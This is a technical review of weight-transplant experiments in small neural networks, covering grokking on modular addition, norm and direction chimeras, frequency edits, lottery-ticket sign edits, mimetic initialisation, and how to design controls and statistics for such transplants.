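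A recipient can also outperform its donor. In a second task, each input had 80,000 entries, and the label depended only on whether the first two had the same sign. Four combinations of signs were possible, but a donor with three hidden units could detect only three and was right about 75% of the time. Which three it detected varied with its starting weights. The recipient still learned to handle all four. Any three combinations are enough to identify the two relevant entries, and the donor had done so, which gave the recipient a useful starting point even though the donor's own solution was incomplete.

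For modular addition, the study measured only speed and accuracy, so it is unclear whether recipients that generalise quickly use the donor's frequencies or different ones. They probably kept the donor's, because an embedding with four numbers per symbol has room for two frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine. Comparing the recipients' frequencies with the donor's would have settled the question.

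### Which parts have to move together

Jia (2026), in *Beyond Embedding Transfer*, transplanted different combinations of parts between transformers of the same size. The parts were the embedding, the readout (which turns the last internal values into a score for each answer) and the blocks (the layers between them). Donors had learned a + b modulo 113, and recipients had to learn 2a + b from a fifth of all pairs. To control for weight size, Jia rescaled every transplanted matrix to the norm of the random matrix it replaced.

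With one-layer transformers and 12 sets of matched seeds, the results were:

| Parts from the donor | Successful runs | Average updates to success | Average test accuracy, first 5,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 | 0.1% |
| Blocks | 0 of 12 | 30,000 | 0.2% |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 | 51.1% |
| Readout | 12 of 12 | 2,596 | 74.2% |
| Embedding and readout | 12 of 12 | 1,675 | 93.8% |
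| Embedding and blocks | 12 of 12 | 1,354 | 96.1% |
| Readout and blocks | 12 of 12 | 1,158 | 97.5% |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 | 99.3% |

A run succeeded if it held at least 90% validation accuracy for 21 checks, spaced 50 updates apart. Unsuccessful runs count as 30,000 updates. The 21 checks span 1,000 updates, so a network with all three parts must have reached 90% almost immediately.

Transplanting the blocks alone did not help, but adding them raised average accuracy by 45 points when the embedding was also transplanted and by 23 points when the readout was. Testing the blocks only on their own would therefore have missed their contribution. The embedding's scale also mattered. When Jia left the donor's embedding at its original norm, the average time to success rose from 4,221 updates to 18,033.

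The transplants ranked differently in two-layer transformers. In the one-layer networks, transplanting the readout and blocks without the embedding had worked almost as well as transplanting all three parts. In the two-layer networks, only 2 of 12 recipients of the readout and blocks reached 95% validation accuracy within 10,000 updates. All 12 recipients of the embedding and readout reached it, after an average of 1,283 updates, compared with 158 for recipients of all three parts. Jia attributes this to the layers of a deeper network depending on an embedding that matches them, which is the problem of badly fitting parts mentioned earlier.

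The fast recipients were not always stable. The two-layer networks that received all three parts first reached 95% after 158 updates, but they took an average of 7,896 updates to hold 90% for 21 checks, again counting failed runs at the update limit.

Jia also trained networks to add handwritten digits modulo 10 from images, this time with a control that replaced the donor's matrices with random ones. Average accuracy over the first 1,000 updates was 64% for networks trained from scratch, 71% with the random matrices, and 87% with a full transplant. However, the control differed from the transplant in norm as well as content, because the random matrices had the donor's original norms while the transplanted ones had been rescaled.

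None of these measurements identifies the inherited solution, and for 2a + b the donor's solution would not be enough. At frequency k, the angle of the answer is

2πk(2a + b)/p = 2π(2k)a/p + 2πkb/p.

To compute 2a + b, the recipient needs frequency k for b but 2k for a, so it must either add the doubled frequency to its embedding or double the angle in a later layer. A recipient that learns 2a + b quickly has benefited from the donor's weights, but it can't have kept the donor's computation unchanged.

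*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) compares solutions without further training. It feeds the hidden values of one network that adds modulo 97 into the readout of another, either unchanged or after a rotation that best aligns the two networks' hidden values. This shows whether the two finished networks are interchangeable. To find out whether early weights lead to one solution or another, an experimenter has to continue training the network from those weights and then check which frequencies it uses.

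### Swapping length and direction

Truong did this with pairs of small transformers, one pair at a time. If θ is the list of all the weights in a network, it can be written as

θ = r·u,

where r is the norm, or length, of the list, and u is its direction, a list of length 1. For a network with only two weights, (3, 4), the norm is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A second network with weights (12, 5) has norm 13 and direction (0.92, 0.38). Combining the first network's norm with the second's direction gives (4.6, 1.9). Truong calls such a combination a chimera.

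Each network had one layer and learned either addition or multiplication modulo 59 from half of all number pairs. Every update used all the training examples, so there was no data order to vary. For each task, Truong split 20 runs into ten pairs, so no seed appeared in more than one pair. Truong took the checkpoints from before grokking and kept training each chimera until it grokked.

For multiplication, the frequencies become visible only after the symbols are reordered. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of a single base, and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Truong therefore ordered the symbols by exponent before looking for waves. This reordering lowered the similarity between two artificial solutions with different frequencies from 0.9998 to 0. Truong also left out the number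 0, because every product with 0 is 0 and a network can learn those cases as a shortcut.

The measure of a solution is the power spectrum of the embedding, which lists how much of the embedding belongs to each frequency. Two spectra have a similarity of 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they share no frequency. Across 32 seeds per task, no two finished networks had a similarity as high as 0.9, and the average was between 0.18 and 0.20. For a chimera made from recipient A and donor B, Truong then calculated

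lean = similarity to B's final spectrum − similarity to A's final spectrum.

A chimera that ended exactly like B would have a lean of 1 minus the similarity between A and B, or about 0.8 on average. One that ended exactly like A would have a lean of about −0.8.

| Starting weights | Average lean, addition | Average lean, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| A's direction, B's norm | −0.719 | −0.719 |
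| A's direction, average of both norms | −0.707 | −0.736 |
| B's direction, A's norm | +0.478 | +0.725 |
| Random direction at the same angle from A as B's, A's norm | −0.031 | −0.051 |

In all 40 full swaps of norm and direction, the chimera ended closer to the run that supplied its direction. The 40 results are not independent, because they come from 20 pairs that were each swapped both ways, but even ten out of ten in one row gives p = 0.002. The chimeras copied that run less exactly for addition with B's direction, where the average lean was about 60% of the maximum.

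The random directions used as the matched control pushed the networks away from A but not towards B. These networks finished with solutions that did not particularly resemble those of either run.

The 40 swaps only rescale checkpoints. A chimera with B's direction and A's norm is B's checkpoint with every weight multiplied by r_A/r_B. The swaps show that this rescaling does not change which solution a checkpoint leads to. The chimeras also started with an empty optimiser state, so the swaps are still causal evidence that the direction of the weights was enough to determine the solution. But Swaroop's results suggest that the frequencies may already have been present in the checkpoints, so the swaps provide little evidence about the random weights from which the runs began.

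### From one run to the other by degrees

Chimeras that mix two directions are a stronger test, since both runs then contribute more than a norm. Truong moved the direction in steps from A's to B's and kept A's norm throughout. If φ is the angle between the two directions, the mixture at a fraction t of the way is

u(t) = [sin((1 − t)φ)·u_A + sin(tφ)·u_B] / sin φ.

This formula follows the shortest path from u_A to u_B on the unit sphere. If the two directions are at right angles, the mixture a quarter of the way along is 0.92·u_A + 0.38·u_B. An ordinary average would cut through the sphere and shorten the weights, by 29% at the halfway point in this example, so the experiment would have changed norm and direction together.

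In each pair, the final solution stayed close to A's over part of the path, then switched to B's and stayed there, rather than changing in proportion to the mixture. Truong first tested steps of 0.25, and on average 82% to 88% of the change in lean fell within a single step. That alone doesn't show that the switch is sudden, because each step covers a quarter of the path. Finer grids of 16 points, tested on a few representative pairs, did show a narrow switch between two flat stretches.

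Competition between frequencies would produce such a switch. A mixed network starts with frequencies from both A and B, at different strengths. If the stronger frequencies suppress the weaker ones during training, a small change in the mixture can reverse the result. Truong also interprets the switch as a choice between competing solutions, but did not track the frequencies through the switch.

Truong used bisection to locate each switch more precisely. Suppose the coarse grid shows that the final solution is A's at t = 0.25 and B's at t = 0.5. The next run starts from the midpoint, 0.375. If it ends with B's solution, the switch lies between 0.25 and 0.375, and the following run starts from 0.3125. Three runs narrow the interval from 0.25 to 1/32, so its midpoint is within 1/64 of the switch. Testing every point at that spacing would take many more full training runs. The method assumes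 that a pair has only one switch and that a repeated run would give the same answer. The finer grids support the first assumption, and Truong found that repeated runs were stable enough to support the second.

### Why some recipients switch earlier

The position of the switch varied widely between pairs and correlated with the recipient's norm. In these networks, a lower norm meant that grokking was closer.

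| Task | Switch point, high-norm recipients | Switch point, low-norm recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.238 to 0.297 | 0.641 to 0.891 |
| Multiplication | 0.235 to 0.443 | 0.678 to 0.856 |

The two groups do not overlap in either task. If the switch point were unrelated to norm, the chance of such a clean separation would be 1/45 (0.022) for addition, where the ten pairs split two against eight, and 1/120 (0.0083) for multiplication, where they split three against seven. The comparison therefore depends on the two or three pairs in the smaller group. Truong chose pairs with large differences in norm, which left little data between the two groups, and so claims only that the groups differ, not that the switch point follows a particular curve.

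Truong concludes that the norm governs how easily a donor's solution can replace the recipient's. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it never changed the norm within a pair while mixing directions, and the recipients' norms varied together with how far each network had progressed. A network close to grokking probably has stronger frequencies of its own, which would be harder for a donor's frequencies to displace, whatever the norm. Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers likewise became harder to divert as training went on.

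The donor may matter just as much. Since the two runs in a pair usually had very different norms, a high-norm recipient tended to have a low-norm donor. Perhaps the mixture behaves like the run closer to grokking unless it contains very little of that run. In that case, exchanging the roles of donor and recipient should turn a switch at 0.27 into one at about 0.73, which is inside the range for low-norm recipients in both tasks. Implanting the same mixed directions at several norms would distinguish between these explanations.

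### Delay, optimiser state and layers

Truong did set the norm directly in the full swaps, and this had a modest effect on when the network grokked. Giving a recipient the donor's norm moved its delay about 30% of the way towards the donor's. If the recipient would have grokked after 2,000 updates and the donor after 4,000, the chimera should grok after about 2,600. The delay moved towards the donor's in 19 of 20 pairs. With three norms per pair (the recipient's, the donor's and their average), the delays came in the expected order in 17 of 20. Swapping the norm of only one group of layers had no such effect.

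When Truong used the recipient's or the donor's Adam moments instead of an empty optimiser state, the average leans moved by at most 0.08, and one of the 80 chimeras in these repeats ended closer to the wrong run. The switch points moved by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, and the high-norm and low-norm groups still did not overlap. The probability from the original experiment, 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, is more reliable than the 6.3 × 10⁻¹² that Truong gets by multiplying the probabilities from all three versions, because multiplying them treats repeats on the same 20 pairs as independent evidence.

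To find out where the solution is stored, Truong swapped the direction of one group of layers at a time, in three pairs per task. For addition, the attention layer, the other hidden layer and the readout each pulled the final solution towards the run they came from, with a lean of about 0.6. Swapping all three together gave a lean of only 0.145. Multiplication showed the same pattern, though the single swaps had smaller effects, from 0.29 to 0.45. Truong has no explanation for the weaker effect of the combined swap, but ruled out unstable training because those networks still reached full accuracy. One possible cause is a mismatch with the embedding, since Jia's two-layer networks also did badly when everything but the embedding came from the donor. Three pairs are too few to conclude much more.

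This measure can't test the effect of swapping the embedding alone, because the lean is calculated from the embedding. A network that receives the donor's embedding will resemble the donor even if the rest of it has inherited nothing, so Truong discards those results as circular. The full swaps, which also transfer the embedding, have a weaker form of this problem. It is weaker because the chimera had to solve the task with the embedding that Truong measured, and weight decay tends to remove frequencies that a network doesn't use. Measuring the frequencies in the readout as well would still have been a useful check.

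In the ordinary runs, the spectrum kept changing after test accuracy had risen, so measuring the frequencies as soon as a network generalised would often have been too early to see them settled. Half of this later change was complete after a median of 350 updates, but 90% took between 1,250 and 1,850 updates.

All of Truong's results come from one small architecture and two closely related tasks, since multiplication modulo 59 without 0 has the same structure as addition modulo 58. Truong also tried a task with a different structure, sparse parity, in which the answer depends on the signs of a few of the many inputs. On this task, the networks grokked cleanly only with weaker weight decay and a smaller step size, and Truong left transplants for later work.

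## Changing one property of the starting weights

Truong's swaps transferred the whole direction of a checkpoint, so they can't show which property of the weights determined which solution the network learned. Editing one property, such as the strength of a single frequency, is a more specific test. Ding and colleagues made such edits in networks that add modulo 59, using fresh random weights instead of partly trained ones.

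### Strengthening one frequency

Each of the 59 numbers had an embedding of 128 values, and two hidden layers of 100 units computed the answer. Training used 80% of all sums and strong weight decay. A random starting embedding contains all 29 frequencies at similar strengths, and training typically reduces all but three to five of them almost to zero.

Ding and colleagues measured strength with a Fourier transform. If E_n is the list of 128 starting values for the number n, the component at frequency k is

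F_k = Σ E_n·exp(−2πikn/59), summed over n from 0 to 58.

The signal of frequency k is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the 128 entries in F_k. In an ordinary random draw, its standard deviation should be only about 9% of its mean, because each entry has random real and imaginary parts, so the signal is a sum of 256 squared random values.

Even these small differences predicted which frequencies survived. The experimenters drew ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, using new hidden-layer weights and a new split into training and test sums for each network. The share of runs in which a frequency survived correlated at 0.85 with the frequency's initial signal (p < 0.001). Because each share averages over many runs, the outcome of a single run is much less certain. Some frequencies with a strong initial signal died out. In the terms used for crossed grids, the correlation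 describes a main effect of the embedding and leaves out its interactions with the other weights and the data.

The correlation could still reflect some other property of the same embeddings, so Ding and colleagues strengthened or weakened the signal of one frequency in an embedding before training. That frequency survived in nearly all runs when its signal was far above the average of the others, and rarely when it was far below.

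Doubling the component of a frequency that holds about 3.4% of the embedding's squared norm also raises the overall norm by 5%. This increase is unlikely to explain the result, because Truong found that rescaling a whole checkpoint left its solution unchanged. The largest edits go well beyond the 9% differences seen in ordinary draws, so the 0.85 correlation is a better guide to how much initial strength matters in normal runs.

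The third experiment used the hand-built embeddings. Two randomly chosen frequencies started with signals in a set ratio, and every other signal started at 0.000001. The stronger frequency always survived, and the weaker one survived more often the closer its starting signal was to the stronger one's.

Initial strength and early growth both help predict which frequencies survive. Frequencies whose signals grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first four updates survived more often. A linear classifier using both measures separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge because only three to five of the 29 frequencies survived, so predicting that none survived would be right 83% to 90% of the time, unless the experimenters balanced the two groups first.

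### Frequencies that return from almost nothing

In some networks with hand-built embeddings, frequencies that had started near zero revived, even though two much stronger ones were available. A strong start therefore makes a frequency likely to survive but isn't necessary. Ding and colleagues don't explain why the weak frequencies revived.

Another set of their experiments suggests a reason. They first trained a network normally and ranked its final frequencies by strength. Then they removed all but one or two frequencies from the starting embedding and trained again:

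| Frequencies left in the starting embedding | Result |
|---|---|
| The strongest from the normal run | The network revived others and ended with four |
| The two strongest from the normal run | The network used only those two and reached a test loss of about 10⁻⁷ |
| One or two chosen at random | The network learned poorly, and at least three frequencies survived |

A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours, as the earlier example showed, so adding more frequencies lowers the loss. The margin also depends on which frequencies are combined. Frequencies 1 and 8 give a margin of 0.32, but 1 and 2 give only 0.03. A random pair may combine poorly, whereas the two strongest survivors of a successful run were already part of a combination that worked. Whether a frequency survives may therefore depend on which others are present as well as on its own strength.

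### A theory of the race inside each unit

He and colleagues derived equations for how frequencies compete within a single hidden unit. Let α be the strength of a frequency in the unit's input weights, β its strength in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ the misalignment of the two waves. Early in training,

dα/dt ≈ 2p·αβ·cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D.

These equations produce the pattern described earlier, in which larger and better-aligned waves grow faster. When D is more than 90°, cos D is negative and the waves shrink until D falls below 90° under the third equation. None of the equations for one frequency contains the values of another, so each frequency grows independently. The winning frequency becomes large so much earlier than the others that they are negligible by comparison.

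The formal proof covers the special case where all frequencies in a unit start with the same α and β and only their phases are random. The frequency with the smallest initial misalignment then stays ahead throughout training, so phase alone determines which frequency dominates. To test the effect of strength as well, He and colleagues trained from a range of starting strengths and misalignments. After 10,000 updates, the waves that had started stronger and better aligned were larger.

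In ordinary random weights, strength should usually determine which of several reasonably well-aligned frequencies dominates. Solving the equations for α = β shows that a wave 60° out of alignment takes only about 8% longer to become very large than a perfectly aligned one, because most of the misalignment disappears early. Doubling both strengths halves the time. Strengths also vary widely within a single unit, with a standard deviation of about half the mean.

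The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Each hidden unit squares its total input.
- The training set contains every possible sum.
- Training is plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, without weight decay.
- The starting weights are so small that the network at first gives all answers nearly equal probability.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, relaxed two of these assumptions. They allowed any smooth unit whose response has a quadratic part, and they added weight decay of strength λ. A frequency then becomes large only if, without weight decay, it would have done so within a time of 1/λ. A frequency that starts twice as strong needs half the time, so doubling the weight decay doubles the starting strength required. In their experiments, most units shrank towards zero, and the few that grew each concentrated on one frequency.

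They also gave 10% of the training examples random labels. Without weight decay, the network memorised the wrong labels and failed on new sums. With weight decay at λ = 0.0005, it learned addition and ignored the wrong labels. At λ = 0.001, it failed to learn.

However, a unit does not always end with one frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proved that a ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, can switch off permanently during training and keep all its frequencies in equal amounts. The starting weights that lead to this have a probability above zero, but it is probably tiny for a large modulus p, because in this construction only one of the p² input pairs activates the unit at the start. The result doesn't contradict the proof for squaring units, because they don't output zero over a whole range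 of inputs.

### How far the theory explains the edits

The theory accounts for the main result of the edits, that a frequency is more likely to survive if it starts stronger. It also suggests why the first few updates help to predict survival. A wave's growth depends on cos D, so its early rate of change reflects its alignment as well as its strength. Ding and colleagues also observed that fewer frequencies survive as weight decay increases, which fits the threshold that Wang and colleagues derived.

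But the edited networks were far from the conditions the theory assumes. Their starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, which is not small. Weight decay also shrank the signals from the beginning, so the frequencies that survived were often those that shrank least, rather than those that grew large first.

The theory also treats each hidden unit separately, so with enough units, every frequency should win in some of them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports this outcome for a generalised form of modular addition, with the surviving frequencies spread evenly across units. In the edited networks, all units received their input through one shared embedding, and only a few frequencies survived in that embedding. Ding and colleagues reproduced how the signals changed using linear equations in which the growth of each frequency depends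 on the strength of others. Some pairs of frequencies supported each other and some competed. Equations without links between frequencies can't capture these interactions.

The revived frequencies are the clearest mismatch. Every term in the equation for α is multiplied by α, so a frequency missing from the input weights should stay missing. At least two effects in real networks could give it the small start it needs, but the experiments don't show which one did. First, He and colleagues found that ReLU units which start with one frequency develop small amounts of its multiples, and modulo a prime every frequency is a multiple of every other. Second, leaving some sums out of the training set adds random errors to the gradients, as Wang and colleagues calculated.

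### Signs, sizes and positions

Solutions to modular addition consist of frequencies, so frequency is an obvious property to edit. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for image classifiers, so in their 2020 study of early training, Frankle and colleagues edited properties that any network has: the sign, size (distance from zero) and position of each weight.

Most of the experiments used ResNet-20, an image classifier with 272,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The experimenters trained it fully, removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values from an early update, and repeated the cycle. The pruned network matched the full network's accuracy with 16.8% of its weights when they were reset to their values from update 500, just over one pass through the data, but not when they were reset to their original random values. The edits were meant to find out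 what had changed during those 500 updates to make the pruned network trainable.

Five runs of each edit gave these results:

| Edit to the early weights | Weights from update 500 | Weights from update 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs, restore the original random sizes | No better than the original random weights | Part of the benefit remained |
| Keep the sizes, restore the original signs | Clearly better than the original random weights | Part of the benefit remained |
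| Shuffle all weights, or all weights within each layer | No better than the original random weights | No better than the original random weights |
| Shuffle within each layer, but only among weights of the same sign | Slightly better than an ordinary shuffle | Much better than an ordinary shuffle |

At update 500, the weights' sizes contributed more to the benefit than their signs. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because restoring the signs disturbed the weights less than restoring the sizes (a standard deviation of 0.033 against 0.042). A weight can change sign only by crossing zero, so many of the weights with new signs were probably still small, and reversing their signs changed them little. By update 2,000, signs and sizes mattered about equally, although only 9% of the signs had changed since update 500.

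Shuffling keeps the same values but removes the benefit, so the benefit depends at least partly on which weight has which value. But a shuffle within layers is a large disturbance, with a standard deviation of 0.143, and random noise could remove the benefit too, so the shuffles don't show that any particular arrangement is the cause. At update 500, the networks tolerated noise of between half and one standard deviation of the original random weights before accuracy fell to the level of an untrained start.

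The labels mattered less than the images. When a network was trained for forty passes to recognise how far a photograph had been rotated, without the usual labels, pruned networks also trained well from the resulting weights. Training on random labels for up to ten passes gave no benefit.

Zhou and colleagues reported in 2019 that signs alone were enough in small image classifiers, but Frankle and colleagues found that this failed in deeper ones. Later work gives signs a larger role. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) took the signs from a sparse network at the end of training and gave them to a new random network, along with the same choice of which weights to keep. After the new network was trained, error rose little along the straight path between its weights and the donor's, and it may have performed as well as the donor. This result is compatible with that of Frankle and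 colleagues if signs carry more of the solution as training continues, which the results for updates 500 and 2,000 also suggest.

Pruning makes all these results harder to interpret, because the choice of which weights to keep comes from a trained network and may contain part of its solution. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tests the starting weights and the choice of connections separately, by redrawing the starting weights while keeping the same connections, and by shuffling which connections remain. Pruned networks that kept both the original starting weights and the original connections did better than either alternative, so both contributed.

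### Patterns shared by many trained networks

Mimetic initialisation draws random starting weights but gives them a statistical pattern found in trained networks. In *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, Trockman and Kolter (2025) aimed to separate two benefits of pretraining: the knowledge stored in the weights and a general arrangement that makes further training easier.

They trained about 10,000 tiny image classifiers with different seeds and calculated how strongly each pair of weights varied together across the networks. Weights in the same row or column of a layer tended to be correlated. The simplest way to imitate this was to add one small constant b to every weight in the first layer of each block:

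W1′ = W1 + b.

In a larger classifier, the constant clearly raised accuracy after 10 to 20 passes through CIFAR-10, but most of the advantage was gone after 50. In a transformer with 22 million weights, trained for 100 passes on ImageNet, accuracy was 68.8% with the constant and 68.4% without it.

Trockman and Kolter also tested whether the constant was only making up for something missing from the network. They tried adding a trainable constant to each layer, and starting the layer's existing offsets at 0.01 or 0.1 instead of zero. Neither change reproduced the gain. When they varied b, accuracy dipped at b = 0, so positive and negative constants both helped.

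Not every pattern in trained networks is useful in the starting weights. In trained vision transformers, the weights of the two layers in a block tended to have opposite signs, but starting new networks with this pattern brought no benefit. Training may produce such a pattern as a by-product.

A gain from mimetic initialisation supports a claim about the pattern because nothing else carries over from the trained networks. The correlations come from thousands of runs, and every new network draws its own values. The experiment compares the average of Y(w, d, 0) over two ways of drawing w, whereas a transplant compares the outcomes of particular values such as w_A and w_B. The gain therefore can't explain why run A differs from run B. If both runs have the pattern, the difference must come from something else. The strength of a frequency is more useful for explaining such differences because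 it varies between ordinary random draws.

A pattern in the starting weights can reproduce more of pretraining's benefit on some tasks than on others. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) tests Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. A network with mimetic starting weights copied strings of 50 characters about as well as a pretrained one. Networks also learned the copying task more easily when every layer started with weights taken from certain pretrained layers, and the pretrained layers that worked best had a structure like the mimetic one.

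The gains on broader language tasks are smaller. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) reports that a BERT model averaged 78.6 on a set of language-understanding tests with ordinary starting weights, 78.9 with mimetic ones, and 79.6 with the scheme the paper proposes. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) takes patterns from the spectra of pretrained weight matrices, but warns that matching a spectrum may discard the specific directions that make those weights effective.

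*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) compares a pattern with trained weights in a 400-million-parameter language model. One version first trained on artificial data from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules. Another started from the mimetic pattern for attention layers, which makes the product of two weight matrices close to a random matrix plus or minus a multiple of the identity matrix. Even with the best of several settings, the pattern improved the loss only marginally, recovering little of the gain from the artificial data. The rest of that gain must depend on something the pattern leaves out, which could be a more complex pattern or the particular values that training produced.

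## Controls and statistics for a transplant

A transplant changes more than the property under test. It also disturbs the recipient's weights, separates layers that trained together, and can leave the optimiser with gradient history from a different network. The control runs therefore need to have the same side effects, and the experiment needs enough independent pairs of runs to distinguish an effect from chance.

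### The effect as an average over pairs

Suppose there are n pairs of runs, each with a donor and a recipient. In pair i, the recipient trains once from the transplanted weights T_i and once from control weights C_i, with the same data order d_i and optimiser state s_i. The difference for that pair is

Δ_i = Y(T_i, d_i, s_i) − Y(C_i, d_i, s_i),

and the estimated effect of the transplant is the average:

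effect = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n)/n.

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) proposes averages of this form as standard causal estimands, the quantities an experiment aims to estimate. For the optimiser state, the estimand is the average over seeds of Y(w, d, s) − Y(w, d, 0), the outcome with the state carried over minus the outcome with it cleared. For data order, the paper compares reshuffling the examples for every pass with drawing each example at random from the whole set. A transplant estimand has the same form but changes the weights.

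If half the donors score above their recipients and half below, a successful transplant raises some scores and lowers others, so the average change is near zero. Reversing the sign of Δ_i wherever the donor scored lower prevents this. Dividing the result by the size of the gap between donor and recipient then gives the share of the difference that the transplant transferred. If the control scores 0.20, the transplant 0.32 and the donor 0.40, the share is 0.12/0.20, or 60%.

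Pairing can also make the estimate more precise. If both scores have variance σ² and correlate at r across pairs, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by four fifths compared with unpaired runs. Long training may remove most of that correlation, since Jordan's copies drifted apart after a change to one weight. The comparison is still unbiased, because random differences between the branches average out to zero.

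In *Neurocomputational Consequences of Evolutionary Connectivity Changes in Perisylvian Language Cortex*, Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller (2017) used pairs of networks to study connections between language areas of the brain. They built 12 networks with random connections, copied each one and removed certain long-distance links from the copy. Each network and its copy then learned the same 14 word patterns. They analysed each pair as if it were one brain tested twice, so differences between the 12 sets of random connections did not obscure the effect of the links.

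### Splitting one run into branches

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe a procedure they call branch-and-hold. Adapted to a transplant, it has these steps:

1. Train the recipient to a chosen update and save everything that affects its later training: the weights, the optimiser state, the position in the step-size schedule, the state of each random number generator and any running statistics.
2. Record which batches come next, including any random alterations of the images.
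3. Copy the saved state into one branch for the transplant and one for each control.
4. Make a single change in each branch.
5. Train all branches on the recorded batches and measure them soon after the change.
6. Continue to the end of training and measure them again.

In the original procedure, the branches train on the same batches only for a limited period after the change. A transplant experiment can keep the data order the same across runs until training ends. The whole experiment then needs repeating with other orders anyway, because the effect of the starting weights may depend on the data order.

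Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values with averages collected during training, called running statistics. Gradient descent does not adjust these averages, so they are easy to forget in a transplant, but they affect the network's outputs. A donor layer used with the recipient's averages may perform badly for that reason alone. Recalculating the averages in every branch after the transplant solves the problem.

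Truong (2026) guarded against two software errors in a study with similar branches, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. The study saved checkpoints of small transformers learning addition modulo 97 and continued each one in two branches, one with three times the usual weight decay for 200 updates. The program checked that the branches did not share memory with the saved checkpoint, because training one branch could otherwise alter the starting point of another. It also read settings such as weight decay from the saved optimiser instead of the configuration file, because the original runs had used values different from those in the file.

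### What each control rules out

Each control keeps one side effect of the transplant and leaves out the donor's relevant content:

| Control | What the recipient receives | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transplant | Its own weights, through the same procedure | The procedure changed the outcome |
| Matched random control | A random change of the same size | Any change this large would do it |
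| Donor of the same behavioural type | Weights from another run that behaves like the recipient | Any trained weights from outside would do it |
| Same optimiser treatment | The control weights, with the state cleared or replaced as in the transplant | The gradient record made the difference |
| Function-preserving rescaling | Its own weights, with the donor's balance of sizes | The new scale changed the speed of learning |

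A self-transplant that returns all of a network's weights should change nothing, and a hash (a short code computed from all the weights) can confirm this. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) applies this check at both ends of a series of transplants between 12-block language models. The hash matched the recipient's when no blocks were copied, and the donor's when all 12 blocks and the embeddings were copied. A second kind of self-transplant puts a network's own trained layers next to fresh random ones. This changes the outcome, as described below for image classifiers.

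The matched random control should be the same size as the transplant in each layer, not just in total. If the transplant changes one layer, random noise of the same total size spread over the whole network can barely disturb that layer. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026), which transplants a language model's internal activity instead of its weights, pairs every real change with 32 random ones. It uses a random change only if its norm, stored as a 16-bit number, exactly equals that of the real change. Using many random changes also makes it possible to calculate a p-value for a single recipient. If the real change were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 33 chance of having the largest effect, so p = 0.03 when it does.

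Pure noise may be too weak a control, because it lacks the ordinary structure of trained weights. In the weight-decay study, Truong asked whether 15 measurements of a checkpoint could identify a checkpoint in another run that would respond in the same way. Adding them to weight norm and loss seemed to improve the matching by 16.1%. Truong then shuffled between runs only the part of the measurements that norm and loss could not predict. The improvement was at least as large in 30% of these shuffles, so most or all of it could have come from information already in norm and loss.

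Another demanding control for a transplant is a donor of the same behavioural type as the recipient. Suppose runs A and C learn strategy 1, and run B learns strategy 2. Weights from B and C are equally foreign to A and have had the same amount of training, so if only B's weights move A towards strategy 2, neither factor explains the change. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) uses comparable controls for transplants of activity, including a donor that holds the same facts in a different order and a transplant to a place that no later step reads.

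An experimenter can clear the optimiser state, keep the recipient's or copy the donor's. Keeping the recipient's state makes the first updates depend partly on gradients computed with other weights. Copying the donor's state transfers something besides the weights. Clearing the state in every branch avoids both problems and makes a good main test, which can be repeated with the other two options, as in Truong's chimera study.

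The optimiser's decay rate β determines how long the choice has a direct effect. Each update multiplies the influence of an old gradient by β, so Sevetlidis and Pavlidis calculate its half-life as log(0.5)/log(β). This is about 7 updates for β = 0.9, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. Adam commonly uses 0.9 for its first moment and 0.999 for its second. The indirect effect can last much longer because the early updates have already changed the weights. If a cleared optimiser needs a gradual increase in step size to restart smoothly, every branch should get the same increase.

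Rescaling controls for differences in learning speed like those in the earlier two-weight example. If a hidden unit is a ReLU, multiplying its incoming weights and offset by a positive number α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula. As a control, an experimenter can give the recipient the donor's balance between incoming and outgoing weights, or first remove the difference in balance from both networks, as Schulz did. Rescaling does not leave the output exactly unchanged for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many transformers use.

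### Why a part from another run may not fit

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its output, but it can spoil a transplant. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two ReLU units whose contributions add up to its output.

| Network | Unit 1 (incoming, outgoing) | Unit 2 (incoming, outgoing) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| A with B's incoming weights | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −x |
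| A with B's first unit | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0 if x is positive, 2x if negative |

A and B behave identically but have the same two units in opposite positions. Copying B's incoming weights into A reverses the sign of every output. Copying B's first unit into A gives A two units for negative inputs and none for positive ones. Averaging all the weights of A and B gives a network that always outputs zero.

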